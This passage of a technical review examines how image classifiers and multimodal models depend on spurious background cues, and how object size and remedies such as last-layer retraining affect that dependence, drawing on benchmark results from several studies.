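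The ranking of models by RFS on Hard ImageNet also conflicts with earlier results. Singla and colleagues found a lower average RCS for transformers than for convolutional networks. On RIVAL10, the ranking depended on the noise level. Transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets under weak noise, but their scores rose as the noise got stronger, while the ResNets' scores hardly changed. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt by shifting attention away from the corrupted region. Training also affects the scores, since DeiT models scored much lower than ordinary vision transformers of the same design. Two transformers and two convolutional networks are too few to settle the question.

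Swin's heat maps are probably uninformative. They barely overlap with the object even on RIVAL20, where Swin clearly uses the object, since graying it lowered the network's accuracy from 86.96% to 30.13%. Setpal and Liu restrict their method to convolutional networks because attention mixes information from distant patches, so a position on a transformer's grid no longer corresponds to one place in the image.

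### Photographs with weak cues

A complementary test uses photographs that contain the object but lack the usual cues. The rankings in Hard ImageNet can be used to find such photographs, so no pictures need to be edited. Moayeri and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 was much less accurate on low-ranked photographs, such as skis without snow or skiers, snorkels without water or people, and howler monkeys without trees.

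Wang and colleagues' own rankings cover the 357 ImageNet classes with at least one known spurious feature. All 89 networks they tested scored 10 to 30 points lower on the ten lowest-ranked validation photographs in each class than on the ten highest-ranked. The variance of this gap was about three times as large between classes as between networks. For pairs of networks, the correlation between their gaps across classes averaged 0.69.

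Global average pooling gives a cue a higher value when it covers more of the picture, so photographs with strong cues should tend to have smaller objects. The low-ranked photographs should therefore show larger objects on average, which would probably make them easier to recognize, yet the networks recognized them less often. However, these photographs may be unusual in other ways, such as showing a monkey from the side instead of from below, and the ranking does not separate the effect of the missing cue from that of the odd viewpoint.

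In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower on the photographs with strong cues. It was 54.2 points lower for "car wheel", because the cue is the body of a car, which is a core feature of several other classes. Many such photographs show two labelled objects, so the network's answer may be reasonable.

These gaps persist in newer multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input. *SpurLens* (2025) measured accuracy gaps tied to spurious cues in five of these models. For the great white shark, each model's largest gap ranged from 7.3 to 20.7 points, and the cue was usually other fish. Picking the largest gap from up to 32 candidate cues inflates these figures somewhat.

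### Retraining the last layer

If a network has learned to detect the object but gives the background too much weight, reweighting its features might be enough to correct this. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which is based on this idea. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, by empirical risk minimization (ERM), then discards its last layer and trains a new one on a small set of pictures in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the label, keeping all the earlier layers fixed.

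The main evidence in "Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" comes from Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water. When every waterbird in the training set appeared on water and every landbird on land, a ResNet-50 scored only 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. With the backgrounds replaced by plain gray, the same model's worst-group accuracy was 94%, so it had learned to tell the birds apart even though its predictions often followed the background. In the standard version, where 95% of the training pictures have the usual background, retraining only the last layer (DFR) raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

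Reweighting can only use information that reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and got better results by retraining on features from all layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on medical images and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious cues. Small objects could be a harder case than Waterbirds because their features contribute little to the global average. Fatima and colleagues note that researchers know less about how well these remedies work when core features vary in size and position.

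Moayeri and colleagues tried DFR on Hard ImageNet, using the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked training photographs in each class. They also tried core risk minimization (CoRM), which adds noise outside the object and penalizes sensitivity there, and they tried combining it with DFR. In every case they trained only a new last layer. All figures except RFS are percentages. Lower is better in the three columns without the object.

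| Network and method | Object visible | Object gray | Box gray | Neighbouring tile | RFS, noise 0.25 | RFS, noise 0.5 | Heat-map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, ordinary | 96.79 | 84.22 | 80.48 | 81.15 | −0.19 | −0.35 | 20.90 |
| DeiT-Small, CoRM | 96.39 | 81.02 | 78.74 | 80.75 | 0.02 | −0.19 | 21.57 |
| DeiT-Small, DFR | 96.66 | 81.28 | 77.01 | 77.94 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 21.63 |
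| DeiT-Small, both | 96.52 | 82.35 | 77.01 | 77.81 | −0.10 | −0.29 | 21.99 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.25 | 75.94 | 69.39 | 67.38 | −0.18 | −0.27 | 18.44 |
| ResNet-50, CoRM | 92.91 | 76.20 | 69.12 | 68.32 | −0.08 | −0.27 | 20.43 |
| ResNet-50, DFR | 94.39 | 73.53 | 67.51 | 66.71 | −0.27 | −0.35 | 18.39 |
| ResNet-50, both | 91.31 | 72.59 | 63.64 | 63.90 | −0.23 | −0.31 | 20.35 |

The two methods did not improve every measure for ResNet-50, although Moayeri and colleagues say they improved all of them. DFR lowered the network's RFS at both noise levels, and CoRM slightly raised its accuracy with the object gray. Combining the methods reduced that accuracy by 3.35 points, but it also lowered accuracy on intact photographs by 2.94 points, so the network still kept about 80% of its accuracy with the object gray, almost the same as before. With only 750 test photographs, differences of a point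 or two may be due to chance. CoRM's clearest gain, DeiT's rise in RFS from −0.19 to 0.02, comes from a test that uses much the same noise as the training.

DFR's small effect may come partly from the photographs used to retrain the layer. In a balanced Waterbirds set, water appears equally often with both kinds of bird, so it doesn't help predict which kind is present. In the Hard ImageNet set, half of the ski photographs have weak cues, but the other half still show snow and skiers, which appear in hardly any other class. Snow therefore remains strong evidence for "ski", and breaking that link would require snowy photographs with other labels.

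Wang and colleagues tuned the last layer only on photographs with weak cues, 100 from each of the 357 classes. For five networks, this reduced the accuracy gap between strong and weak cues by 10 to 20 points, to under 5, and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Tuning on random photographs did not close the gap. The smaller gap is consistent with the weak effect on Hard ImageNet, because a network can get better at recognizing skis on a wall and still label an empty slope "ski".

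In 2026, Setpal and Liu achieved much larger reductions by building their heat maps into the training of ResNet-50. Ordinary training rewards a grid cell for favouring the correct class wherever the cell lies. Their loss, context-regularized cross-entropy (CR-CE), penalizes background cells for favouring any class over another, including the correct one. It needs masks only during training. They also tried the network with a final grid of 14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7. The accuracies are again percentages.

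| Training | Object visible | Object gray | Box gray | Neighbouring tile | RFS, noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 × 7 | 95.82 | 82.40 | 79.38 | 77.11 | −0.21 |
| CR-CE, 7 × 7 | 91.42 | 50.09 | 45.78 | 46.98 | 0.10 |
| CR-CE, 14 × 14 | 88.53 | 37.07 | 32.44 | 32.76 | 0.17 |

None of the earlier methods Setpal and Liu tested brought accuracy below 70% when the object was grayed out. CR-CE did, and it also made RFS positive, but its finer-grid version lowered accuracy on intact photographs by more than seven points. They attribute the size of this drop to how little of the picture the objects fill.

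Even the finer version gave the original label to 37% of the photographs without their objects, compared with about 7% expected from random guessing among fifteen classes. One likely reason is that the penalty applies to positions on the final grid, not to pixels. A cell over the object also receives information from the surrounding snow or water through its receptive field, and CR-CE doesn't prevent the classifier from using it.

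## What happens when only the object's size changes

Shrinking an object in an ordinary scene brings more background into view, but it also removes fine detail and may make the object's parts smaller than those in most training images. Only the extra background involves spurious features. Researchers can partly separate these effects by choosing what to resize.

| Change to the picture | Detail on the object | Object's size in pixels | Object share |
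|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the whole image | Less | Smaller | Same |
| Shrink the whole image, then enlarge it again | Less | Same | Same |
| Shrink the object on a blank background | Less | Smaller | Smaller |
| Shrink the object in a scene | Less | Smaller | Smaller, with more scene visible |

### Why a filter works at every position but not at every size

At position x, a filter w gives the response

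(w ∗ f)(x) = ∫ w(u) · f(x − u) du,

where f is the image and the integral stands for the sum over pixels. If the object moves, the response moves with it and otherwise stays the same, because every position uses the same w. Now enlarge the image s times, so that its value at x is f(x/s). The old response reappears, also enlarged, if the filter grows by the same factor:

∫ s⁻² · w(u/s) · f((x − u)/s) du = (w ∗ f)(x/s).

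The factor s⁻² compensates for the filter's larger area. An ordinary network does not enlarge its filters this way, so it responds predictably to a shift but not to a change of scale, as Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) note in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*.

Global average pooling also reduces a smaller object's contribution to every class score. If the object's width is halved, it covers about a quarter as many grid positions, so its contribution falls to about a quarter. If the rest of the picture contributed nothing, all the scores would shrink together, apart from the constants b(k), so the network's confidence would fall but the order of the classes would hardly change. On a blank background, a wrong label is therefore more likely to come from lost detail or unfamiliar size than from averaging alone.

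The missing step can be built into a network. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) run the same learned weights with filters of several sizes and combine the results. They trained on objects of a single size and tested over a fourfold range of sizes, and accuracy held up well. Ordinary networks generally do very badly on such tests. Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute this to networks interpolating between training examples and extrapolating poorly beyond them. Their test images were clothes, traffic signs, aerial views and simple object photographs, not the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. ImageNet training also includes objects of many sizes, so a network trained on it has to extrapolate less.

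### Shrinking whole images and enlarging them again

Singh and Davis tested how losing detail affects an ImageNet classifier's accuracy when the object still fills the same part of the image. They shrank the validation images to 48, 64, 80, 96 or 128 pixels a side, enlarged them to 224, and gave them to a ResNet-101 trained on ordinary images. Accuracy fell as the images were shrunk further.

A 48 × 48 image has 2,304 pixels, about as many as an object that fills 4.6% of a usual 224 × 224 image. The test therefore imitates the poor detail of a small object without adding more background around it.

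Singh and Davis then compared three versions of ResNet-101, at original sizes of 48 and 96 pixels.

| Network | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | Full resolution | Small images enlarged to 224 pixels |
| CNN-S | Small | Small images at their own size |
| CNN-B-FT | Full resolution, then small images enlarged to 224 pixels | Small images enlarged to 224 pixels |

The first layer of CNN-S is designed to keep more detail, because the usual first layer and pooling step could discard most of the information in a tiny image. Singh and Davis used 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 1 for 48-pixel images and 5 × 5 windows with a stride of 2 for 96-pixel images.

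The paper plots the accuracies instead of listing them. At both sizes, CNN-B did worst, CNN-S did significantly better, and CNN-B-FT did best.

CNN-B and CNN-B-FT have the same architecture and were tested on the same images, so lost detail cannot explain the difference in their accuracy. CNN-B must have failed on some images that still contained enough information to identify the object. It had not learned to classify blurred images, and further training on them corrected part of the problem. Lost detail could account for at most the remaining gap between CNN-B-FT's accuracy on these images and accuracy on full-resolution images, and better training might narrow that gap further.

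The comparison with CNN-S is harder to interpret because CNN-B-FT was trained twice, once on sharp images, and uses far more computation per image. Singh and Davis conclude that filters learned from sharp, large objects are also useful for small ones, and that enlarging the image works better than designing a network for small inputs. The experiment supports this as practical advice, but it doesn't show which of CNN-B-FT's advantages mattered most.

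Once enlarged, the objects were as many pixels wide as in the original test images, so the unfamiliar feature in this experiment is their blur rather than their size.

### Objects look larger in training than in testing

Touvron and colleagues found that, under the standard procedure for training classifiers, objects tend to look larger in training than at test time. In training, the procedure cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area, or 54% on average, and stretches it to 224 × 224 pixels. At test time, it takes a fixed central square, which covers about 77% of a square photograph, according to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020). The test crop usually fits more of the scene into the same number of pixels, so each object takes up fewer of them.

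For a square photograph, the ratio of an object's width at test time to its width in training is

r(test) / r(train) = σ · (256/224),

where σ is the side of the training rectangle divided by the side of the photograph. Averaged over the random rectangles, the ratio is about 0.80. For the smallest rectangles it is about a third.

If this matters, larger test images should help, and the best size should be near 224/0.80 = 280 pixels. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, trained at 224 pixels, on images of eight sizes.

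| Side of test image (pixels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

Accuracy was highest at 288 pixels. The object filled the same share of the image at every size, so the amount of background cannot explain the 1.4-point gain. Extra detail could have helped, since a 288-pixel image contains 65% more pixels than a 224-pixel one. But that explanation is less likely because networks trained at 160 pixels did better in tests at 224 than networks trained at 224, even though their training images were less detailed. Extra detail also cannot explain why accuracy fell again above 320 pixels.

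Another reason for the very low score at 64 pixels is that the final grid is only 2 × 2, and an average over four positions varies much more than an average over 49. The share of averaged features equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. The last layer had learned its weights on a different range of values. Touvron and colleagues corrected for this by retraining only the last layer and the step before pooling that normalizes each feature to a standard mean and spread. This raised the best accuracy to 79.0%, now at 384 pixels. Some of the apparent failure to recognize objects at a new size therefore occurs because the last layers are not adjusted to the new averages.

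The same pattern appears in newer networks. *ILIAS* (2025) tested twelve of them at 224, 384, 512 and 724 pixels on finding other photographs of a particular object. All twelve did best at a higher resolution than they were trained at. One version of SigLIP, a network that learned from pictures and captions, scored 9.1 out of 100 at 224 pixels, its training resolution, 14.1 at 384 and 6.1 at 724. Another version, trained at 512 pixels, scored 0.1 at 224 and 20.2 at 724.

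### Objects on blank backgrounds

Resizing a whole image doesn't change the share of it that the object fills. Herranz, Jiang and Li (2018), in *Scene recognition with CNNs*, varied that share. They took 100 pictures of each of 75 kinds of object, such as armchairs and streetlights, from SUN397, a collection of photographs of places. They centered each object, enlarged it until it filled the picture, and then shrank it in steps to 10% of that size. They removed everything outside the object's outline in one version and kept the surroundings in the other, so that more of the scene appeared as the object shrank.

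The comparison used two copies of AlexNet, one trained to recognize the classes of ImageNet and the other trained to name scenes from the Places collection. For each copy, a simple classifier learned to name the objects from the 4,096 features before the final layer. Half the pictures were used to train this classifier and half to test it.

With the background removed, both networks did best when the object was above 70–80% of full size, and both got worse at a similar rate as it shrank. This is direct evidence that they are sensitive to scale, because there was no scene to mislead them. If the percentages refer to width, an object at 70% fills about half the image at most, which is close to the average that Fatima and colleagues measured for ImageNet. The ImageNet network was slightly better than the Places network on large objects, even though Places contains objects more like the ones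 in the test. Herranz and colleagues suggest that training on objects of a similar size may matter more than training on similar objects.

The drop could come from the unfamiliar size, the loss of detail, or both, since an object at 10% of full size is only about 23 pixels wide. The result also depends on the object sizes used to train the simple classifier, which the description of the experiment does not include. If that classifier was trained only on large objects, some of the drop is due to the classifier rather than AlexNet.

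When the surroundings were kept, the two networks were about equally accurate on objects near full size, but the Places network was much better on small ones. The two had declined together on blank backgrounds, so the difference must come from how they handle the scene. Herranz and colleagues think the Places network had learned how objects relate to their settings.

Even so, accuracy was lower with the objects' own surroundings than without them, although those surroundings might have been expected to help. Removing the background may have made the task artificially easy because it shows exactly where the object ends. The simple classifier also had only 50 training pictures per class from which to learn which settings go with which objects.

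Herranz and colleagues found similar size preferences when the task was to name the scene. They enlarged photographs to as much as 1,827 pixels and cut them into 227-pixel patches. The Places network was better on whole scenes, and the ImageNet network was better once a patch covered less than about 35% of the photograph's width. Using each network at a size that suited it gave 64.10% accuracy on SUN397. The Places network alone reached 63.81% with seven sizes, and the ImageNet network 58.71%.

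### Accuracy by object area

In a larger test, *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) pasted cut-out objects onto nature photographs that had no prominent object of their own. The collection has 867 backgrounds and 614 objects from 62 classes. The 92,884 images that vary size show upright, centered objects covering from 1% to 100% of the image's area, in steps of 1%.

Two copies of ResNet-50 that normalize features differently between layers were compared on objects of different sizes. Batch normalization, the usual method, uses averages taken over many training images, while group normalization uses only the image being classified. The network with group normalization was more accurate on smaller objects, and the one with batch normalization was more accurate once the object covered at least 40% of the image. This may be because the stored averages come from ImageNet photographs,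 where objects are large, and suit small objects less well. Whatever the cause, two networks with the same layers and training images can rank differently depending on object size, and a single accuracy figure may not show this.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the pasted images, compared a ResNet-50 and a larger ResNet-101 after training on sets of different sizes. Both models became less sensitive to object size as the training set grew. The pasted images vary size and position more finely than any other property, and Fatima and colleagues later found that changing an object's size affects accuracy far more than moving it.

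SI-Score controls the background better than ordinary photographs do, but not completely. Each object still appears against a landscape, which fills 99% of the image when the object covers 1%. Yung and colleagues dropped images in which more than 5% of the object lay outside the frame. This probably removed long, thin objects at the largest sizes, so the two ends of the curves may be based on slightly different sets of objects.

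### What detectors use at different sizes

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, have to handle a much wider range of object sizes than classifiers do. In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) examined what detectors respond to at each size. They adjusted an image's pixels until the detector gave high confidence to, for example, a dog in a box of a chosen size, from 32 to 512 pixels a side.

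For small boxes, the resulting images showed an object with a clear overall shape in a typical setting, such as a dog near people or a car on a road. Images for the largest boxes showed disconnected parts and textures with little setting. Unrequested objects also appeared. When Cao and Johnson generated 1,000 images for each category, people appeared near more than 20% of the beds, but beds rarely appeared near people.

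When objects in real photographs were repainted in another style, with the pixels around them unchanged, the detectors' confidence fell for objects of all sizes, but much more for large ones. This is good evidence that texture matters more when the object is large. The evidence on context is weaker, because it comes from the generated images alone. In those images, a small box leaves plenty of room for a road or a person, while a 512-pixel box leaves very little, so some of the difference between small and large objects would appear even if the detector relied on context equally at every size. Removing the surroundings of real objects of different sizes would have been a more direct test.

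Pooling gives another reason for detectors to be less certain about small objects. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) treats the features inside a box as a signal plus random noise at each position. Averaging over |R| positions leaves a noise variance of

Var ∝ σ² / |R|,

where σ² is the variance at one position. Halving an object's width leaves a quarter of the positions and doubles the typical error. The calculation assumes that the noise differs independently from one position to the next. Neighbouring positions share most of their receptive fields, so the real effect of size on noise is probably smaller.

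Singh and Davis also tried to train detectors to find small objects, but the obvious methods helped little. They scored each detector on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when objects are named correctly and boxes are placed accurately.

| Training | Score on small objects |
|---|---|
| Enlarged images, only objects under 80 pixels | 16.4 |
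| Images of 800 × 1,400 pixels, all objects | 19.6 |
| Images of 1,400 × 2,000 pixels, all objects | 19.9 |
| Images at several random sizes, all objects | 19.5 |
| Images at several sizes, ignoring objects that come out too large or too small | 21.4 |

Training only on small objects gave the worst result, because it discarded about 30% of the examples and with them much of the variety in pose and appearance. Training at random sizes was no better than training at one size. The last method worked best because it used every object, but only at enlargements that brought it close to the size the network already handled well. It is evidently hard to train one set of filters for all sizes, even when the training images include them all. Combining coarse and fine grids inside the network does not remove the problem. *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* (Singh, Najibi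 and colleagues, 2021) notes that the score of RetinaNet, a detector that combines grids this way, fell from 37.8 to 31.9 on objects of all sizes when its input shrank from 800 pixels to 400.

### Measurements since 2025

Newer networks are still sensitive to size, though the better ones are less so. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, shrank whole ImageNet images and tested 20 classifiers, from ResNet-18 to ConvNeXt and vision transformers. The characteristic scale of a network is the smallest image scale at which it keeps a fixed fraction of its normal accuracy, so lower is better. It was closely related to accuracy A on full-size images, with a correlation of −0.89:

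characteristic scale = 1.639 − 1.282 · A.

A network with 80% accuracy would thus tolerate images scaled down to 0.61, and one with 70% accuracy only to 0.74. Once accuracy was known, the number of weights barely improved the prediction. The type of network also barely improved it, but 20 networks of seven types are too few to rule out a real difference between types.

The study seems to describe the exceptions backwards. It calls Swin-T more tolerant than its accuracy predicts, but Swin-T's characteristic scale was 0.057 higher than predicted, which by the study's definition means it needed larger images. MobileNetV2 was the more tolerant model, with a characteristic scale 0.055 lower than predicted.

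Object size has a large effect on multimodal models when the answer depends on fine detail. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about text in photographs, sorted by the share of the image that the answer occupied. The last column shows accuracy on the smallest answers when the model also received an enlarged crop of the area containing the answer.

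| Model | Under 0.5% of the image | 0.5–5% | 5% or more | Under 0.5%, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13% | 19.57% | 36.32% | 55.76% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79% | 30.58% | 45.30% | 69.60% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38% | 47.74% | 50.65% | 69.95% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42% | 65.09% | 68.60% | 70.35% |
| GPT-4o | 65.76% | 72.81% | 69.17% | 75.63% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors, because they kept the question the same and added only a crop. But besides enlarging the text, the crop showed the models where the answer was and removed the surroundings. The researchers argue that being shown the location doesn't explain the improvement, because the models' measured attention was concentrated on the right place even when the answer was wrong. With crops, four of the five models did better on the smallest answers than on the largest, so the questions about small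 text may have been easier to begin with. If so, the figures without crops understate how much small size reduces accuracy.

Reading tiny text is an extreme case, but small objects are also difficult for models. In *CIVET* (2025), every model, including CLIP and Qwen2-VL, was less accurate on smaller objects in most tests. *AVA-Bench* (2025) found that networks differ more in how well they locate objects as the objects get smaller.

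Familiarity seems to matter here too. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on characters of different sizes. Both were almost perfect at every size with English letters, printed or handwritten, but did much worse with less familiar scripts. This would be consistent with models learning to recognize particular shapes at different sizes without learning to handle size changes in general. But accuracy on the less familiar scripts was low at every size, so the models may simply have been bad at telling those characters apart.

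*Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) contains the recent test that comes closest to changing only an object's size. Twelve multimodal models estimated a quantity from a picture of an object with its background removed. Enlarging the object 1.4 times changed the share of accurate estimates by no more than two points for any model. Shrinking it to 0.6 times its size lowered that share by between 2.6 and 6.1 points for five of the models. In most cases the estimates became less reliable without becoming consistently smaller, so the models were not simply mistaking a small picture for a small object. A misleading scene cannot explain the losses, because the pictures had no background, and the losses are much smaller than those for tiny text. However, estimating a quantity is a different task from choosing a label, and even the shrunken objects appeared far larger than a hockey puck does in a photograph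 of a match.

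## Small objects placed on misleading backgrounds

Most of the resizing experiments either removed the scene or used one associated with no particular label. Fatima and colleagues put objects on scenes associated with the wrong label. Their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet (not the same as Moayeri and colleagues' Hard ImageNet), shows each object at three sizes, in two positions and on two backgrounds. Every version contains the same objects, so the results cannot be explained by differences between classes, as they could be in comparisons of ordinary photographs. For example, ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022, correctly labels a pasted goldfish that is 112 pixels wide but labels it a sea lion at 84 pixels.

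The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In both the preprint and the published abstract, Fatima and colleagues conclude that most models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the center, and that current remedies ignore object size and position. The figures below come from the preprint.

### Cutting, filling and pasting

Fatima and colleagues treat everything inside ImageNet's bounding box as the core region and copy that rectangle out of the photograph. They then remove the object from the photograph with Segment Anything and LaMa, as in their test of backgrounds alone, after widening its outline slightly so that none of its edge remains. They resize the filled picture to 224 × 224 pixels to make the background. Finally, they stretch or shrink the copied rectangle to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, which covers 6.25%,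 14.1% or 25% of the picture, and paste it in the center or the top right corner.

Each object is placed either on its original background, with the hole filled, or on a background from another class. Fatima and colleagues call the second kind "random", but each class always takes its backgrounds from the same other class. If goldfish are paired with sea lions, for example, every goldfish appears on a background from a sea lion photograph. This fixed pairing matters little when testing an existing network, but it is a problem when training a network on the images.

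The test images come from ImageNet's validation set, with fifty per class for each combination of size, position and background. Each accuracy is therefore calculated from about 50,000 images, which keeps random sampling error below half a percentage point.

### What a change of background costs

ResNet-50 scored 80.20% on ordinary validation photographs, and ConvNeXt-Base scored 85.86%. The table gives their accuracy on the pasted pictures, in percent. The last column gives the drop in percentage points when the background changes and the object is in the center.

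| Network | Object's side | Center, own background | Corner, own | Center, other class | Corner, other class | Loss in the center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56 | 45.79 | 36.74 | 11.83 | 6.78 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 84 | 62.19 | 56.80 | 23.37 | 24.19 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 112 | 72.43 | 70.22 | 55.85 | 55.62 | 16.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 56 | 59.62 | 50.14 | 20.15 | 14.98 | 39.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84 | 74.42 | 70.05 | 50.81 | 46.47 | 23.6 |
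| ConvNeXt-Base | 112 | 79.82 | 76.54 | 67.43 | 60.92 | 12.4 |

Shrinking the object lowers ResNet-50's accuracy even on its own class's background. Accuracy falls 27 points from the largest size to the smallest on that background, and 44 points on the other class's background.

When the background changes, both networks keep a smaller share of their accuracy on smaller objects. ResNet-50 keeps 26% of its accuracy at the smallest size, 38% at the middle size and 77% at the largest, while ConvNeXt keeps 34%, 68% and 84%. ResNet-50's loss in percentage points peaks at the middle size, which seems to contradict the idea that smaller objects leave a network more dependent on the scene. This is partly because its accuracy at the smallest size, 56 pixels, is only 46% before the change, and it loses 34 points from there.

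Odds give a stricter check. In the earlier calculation with the fish and the leafy background, the leaves divided the odds of "fish" by the same factor whether the fish was clear or blurred. If classifiers worked that way, changing the background should divide the odds of a correct answer by about the same factor at every object size. For ResNet-50, the factor is 6.3 at 56 pixels, 5.4 at 84 and 2.1 at 112. The comparison is rough, since accuracy over many pictures is not the same as the odds within one. Still, the background appears to have more influence when the object is small, beyond what weaker evidence from the object would produce by itself. Some of this is because the smallest square leaves 94% of the background uncovered, compared with 75% for the largest.

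Nauen and colleagues later ran the same test on ten networks of their own. With the object in the center, their ResNet-50 lost 26 points at the smallest size, 21 at the middle size and 16 at the largest. The loss shrank steadily with size in eight of the ten networks. All ten kept a larger fraction of their accuracy as the object grew, so this trend is much better established than the 39-point loss at the middle size.

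### Backgrounds with strong cues

For a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues took backgrounds from ten classes whose images ConvNeXt-Base often still classified correctly after the object was painted out, including "snorkel", "volleyball", "canoe" and "geyser". (The preprint says ten but lists eleven.) The objects came from ten classes whose images the network rarely classified correctly without the object: nine dog breeds and the box turtle.

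| Network | Object's side | Center, own background | Corner, own | Center, strong cue | Corner, strong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56 | 45.0 | 29.6 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 84 | 70.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 112 | 79.4 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 28.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 56 | 57.4 | 38.6 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 112 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 45.4 | 17.0 |

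ResNet-50 classified none of the smallest corner objects correctly. With ten classes, the test probably used 500 pictures, so the true accuracy could be slightly above zero. The test was also designed to be a bad case, like the backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues searched for to fool a network.

The row for the largest objects indicates that a background with a strong enough cue can mislead a classifier even when the object is large. ResNet-50 recognizes dogs that fill a quarter of the picture on their own backgrounds more often than the average ImageNet object of that size. With the dog in the center of a strongly cued background, the model's accuracy falls by 44 points, compared with 17 on ordinary mismatched backgrounds.

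This version also helps separate the loss of a helpful cue from the effect of a misleading one. The dogs' original backgrounds offered little help, because Fatima and colleagues had picked classes that the network could not identify from the background. The misleading new background should therefore account for most of the 44 points.

Choosing backgrounds from the classes that kept their labels most often favours distinctive settings, but it also favours pictures in which a second object, such as another canoe, stayed in view because its bounding box was missing.

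### Augmentation and training on captions

Standard training already uses augmentation to vary the images a network sees. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation with one trained on heavily altered images. The alterations included automatically chosen changes of colour and shape, randomly erased rectangles, and mixtures of two photographs. They also tested ViT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

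| Network | Object's side | Center, own background | Corner, own | Center, other class | Corner, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 56 | 38.62 | 32.53 | 8.71 | 7.03 |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 84 | 56.46 | 52.47 | 28.44 | 27.37 |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 112 | 65.87 | 64.16 | 46.58 | 46.57 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 56 | 49.14 | 38.47 | 13.19 | 4.49 |
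| ResNet-50, augmented | 84 | 65.74 | 58.48 | 33.30 | 20.01 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 112 | 72.93 | 68.19 | 45.12 | 36.40 |
| ViT-Base, CLIP | 56 | 44.78 | 39.37 | 7.15 | 5.57 |
| ViT-Base, CLIP | 84 | 63.65 | 58.83 | 28.56 | 25.46 |
| ViT-Base, CLIP | 112 | 71.31 | 70.46 | 46.43 | 47.93 |

Augmentation raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.13% to 80.33%, and it also raised accuracy on every kind of pasted picture in which the object had its own background. On other classes' backgrounds, accuracy fell for objects of all three sizes in the corner, by ten points for the largest. For objects in the center of those backgrounds, it rose for the two smaller sizes and fell slightly for the largest, although the preprint's text describes a general improvement there.

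The loss from changing the background grew at every object size. For centered objects, it rose from 30, 28 and 19 points to 36, 32 and 28. Fatima and colleagues suggest that augmentation that ignores spurious features may highlight them. Random erasing could do this, because when the erased rectangle covers the object, the network trains on the scene alone with the label unchanged, much as it does when a random crop misses a hockey puck. This is a guess, since the comparison doesn't test any alteration separately.

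The CLIP-trained transformer lost 38, 35 and 25 points with objects in the center. On other classes' backgrounds, it was less accurate than the augmented ResNet-50 for centered objects at the two smaller sizes. For objects in the corner, it was more accurate at all three sizes, by more than 11 points at the largest. The two networks differ in both design and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from captions.

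### Training on the pasted pictures

Fatima and colleagues then fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on pasted pictures made from ImageNet's training photographs. They classed the twelve combinations as easy (the two larger sizes on their own background), hard (the two smaller sizes on another class's background) or medium (the other four). To imitate the scarcity of hard pictures in ImageNet, they used 80 pictures per class for each easy combination and 10 for each of the others, for a total of 400 per class.

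| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.39% | 48.50% | 16.54% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 74.84% | 66.67% | 57.56% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.90% | 53.09% | 46.49% |
| DFR | 72.47% | 65.65% | 59.79% |

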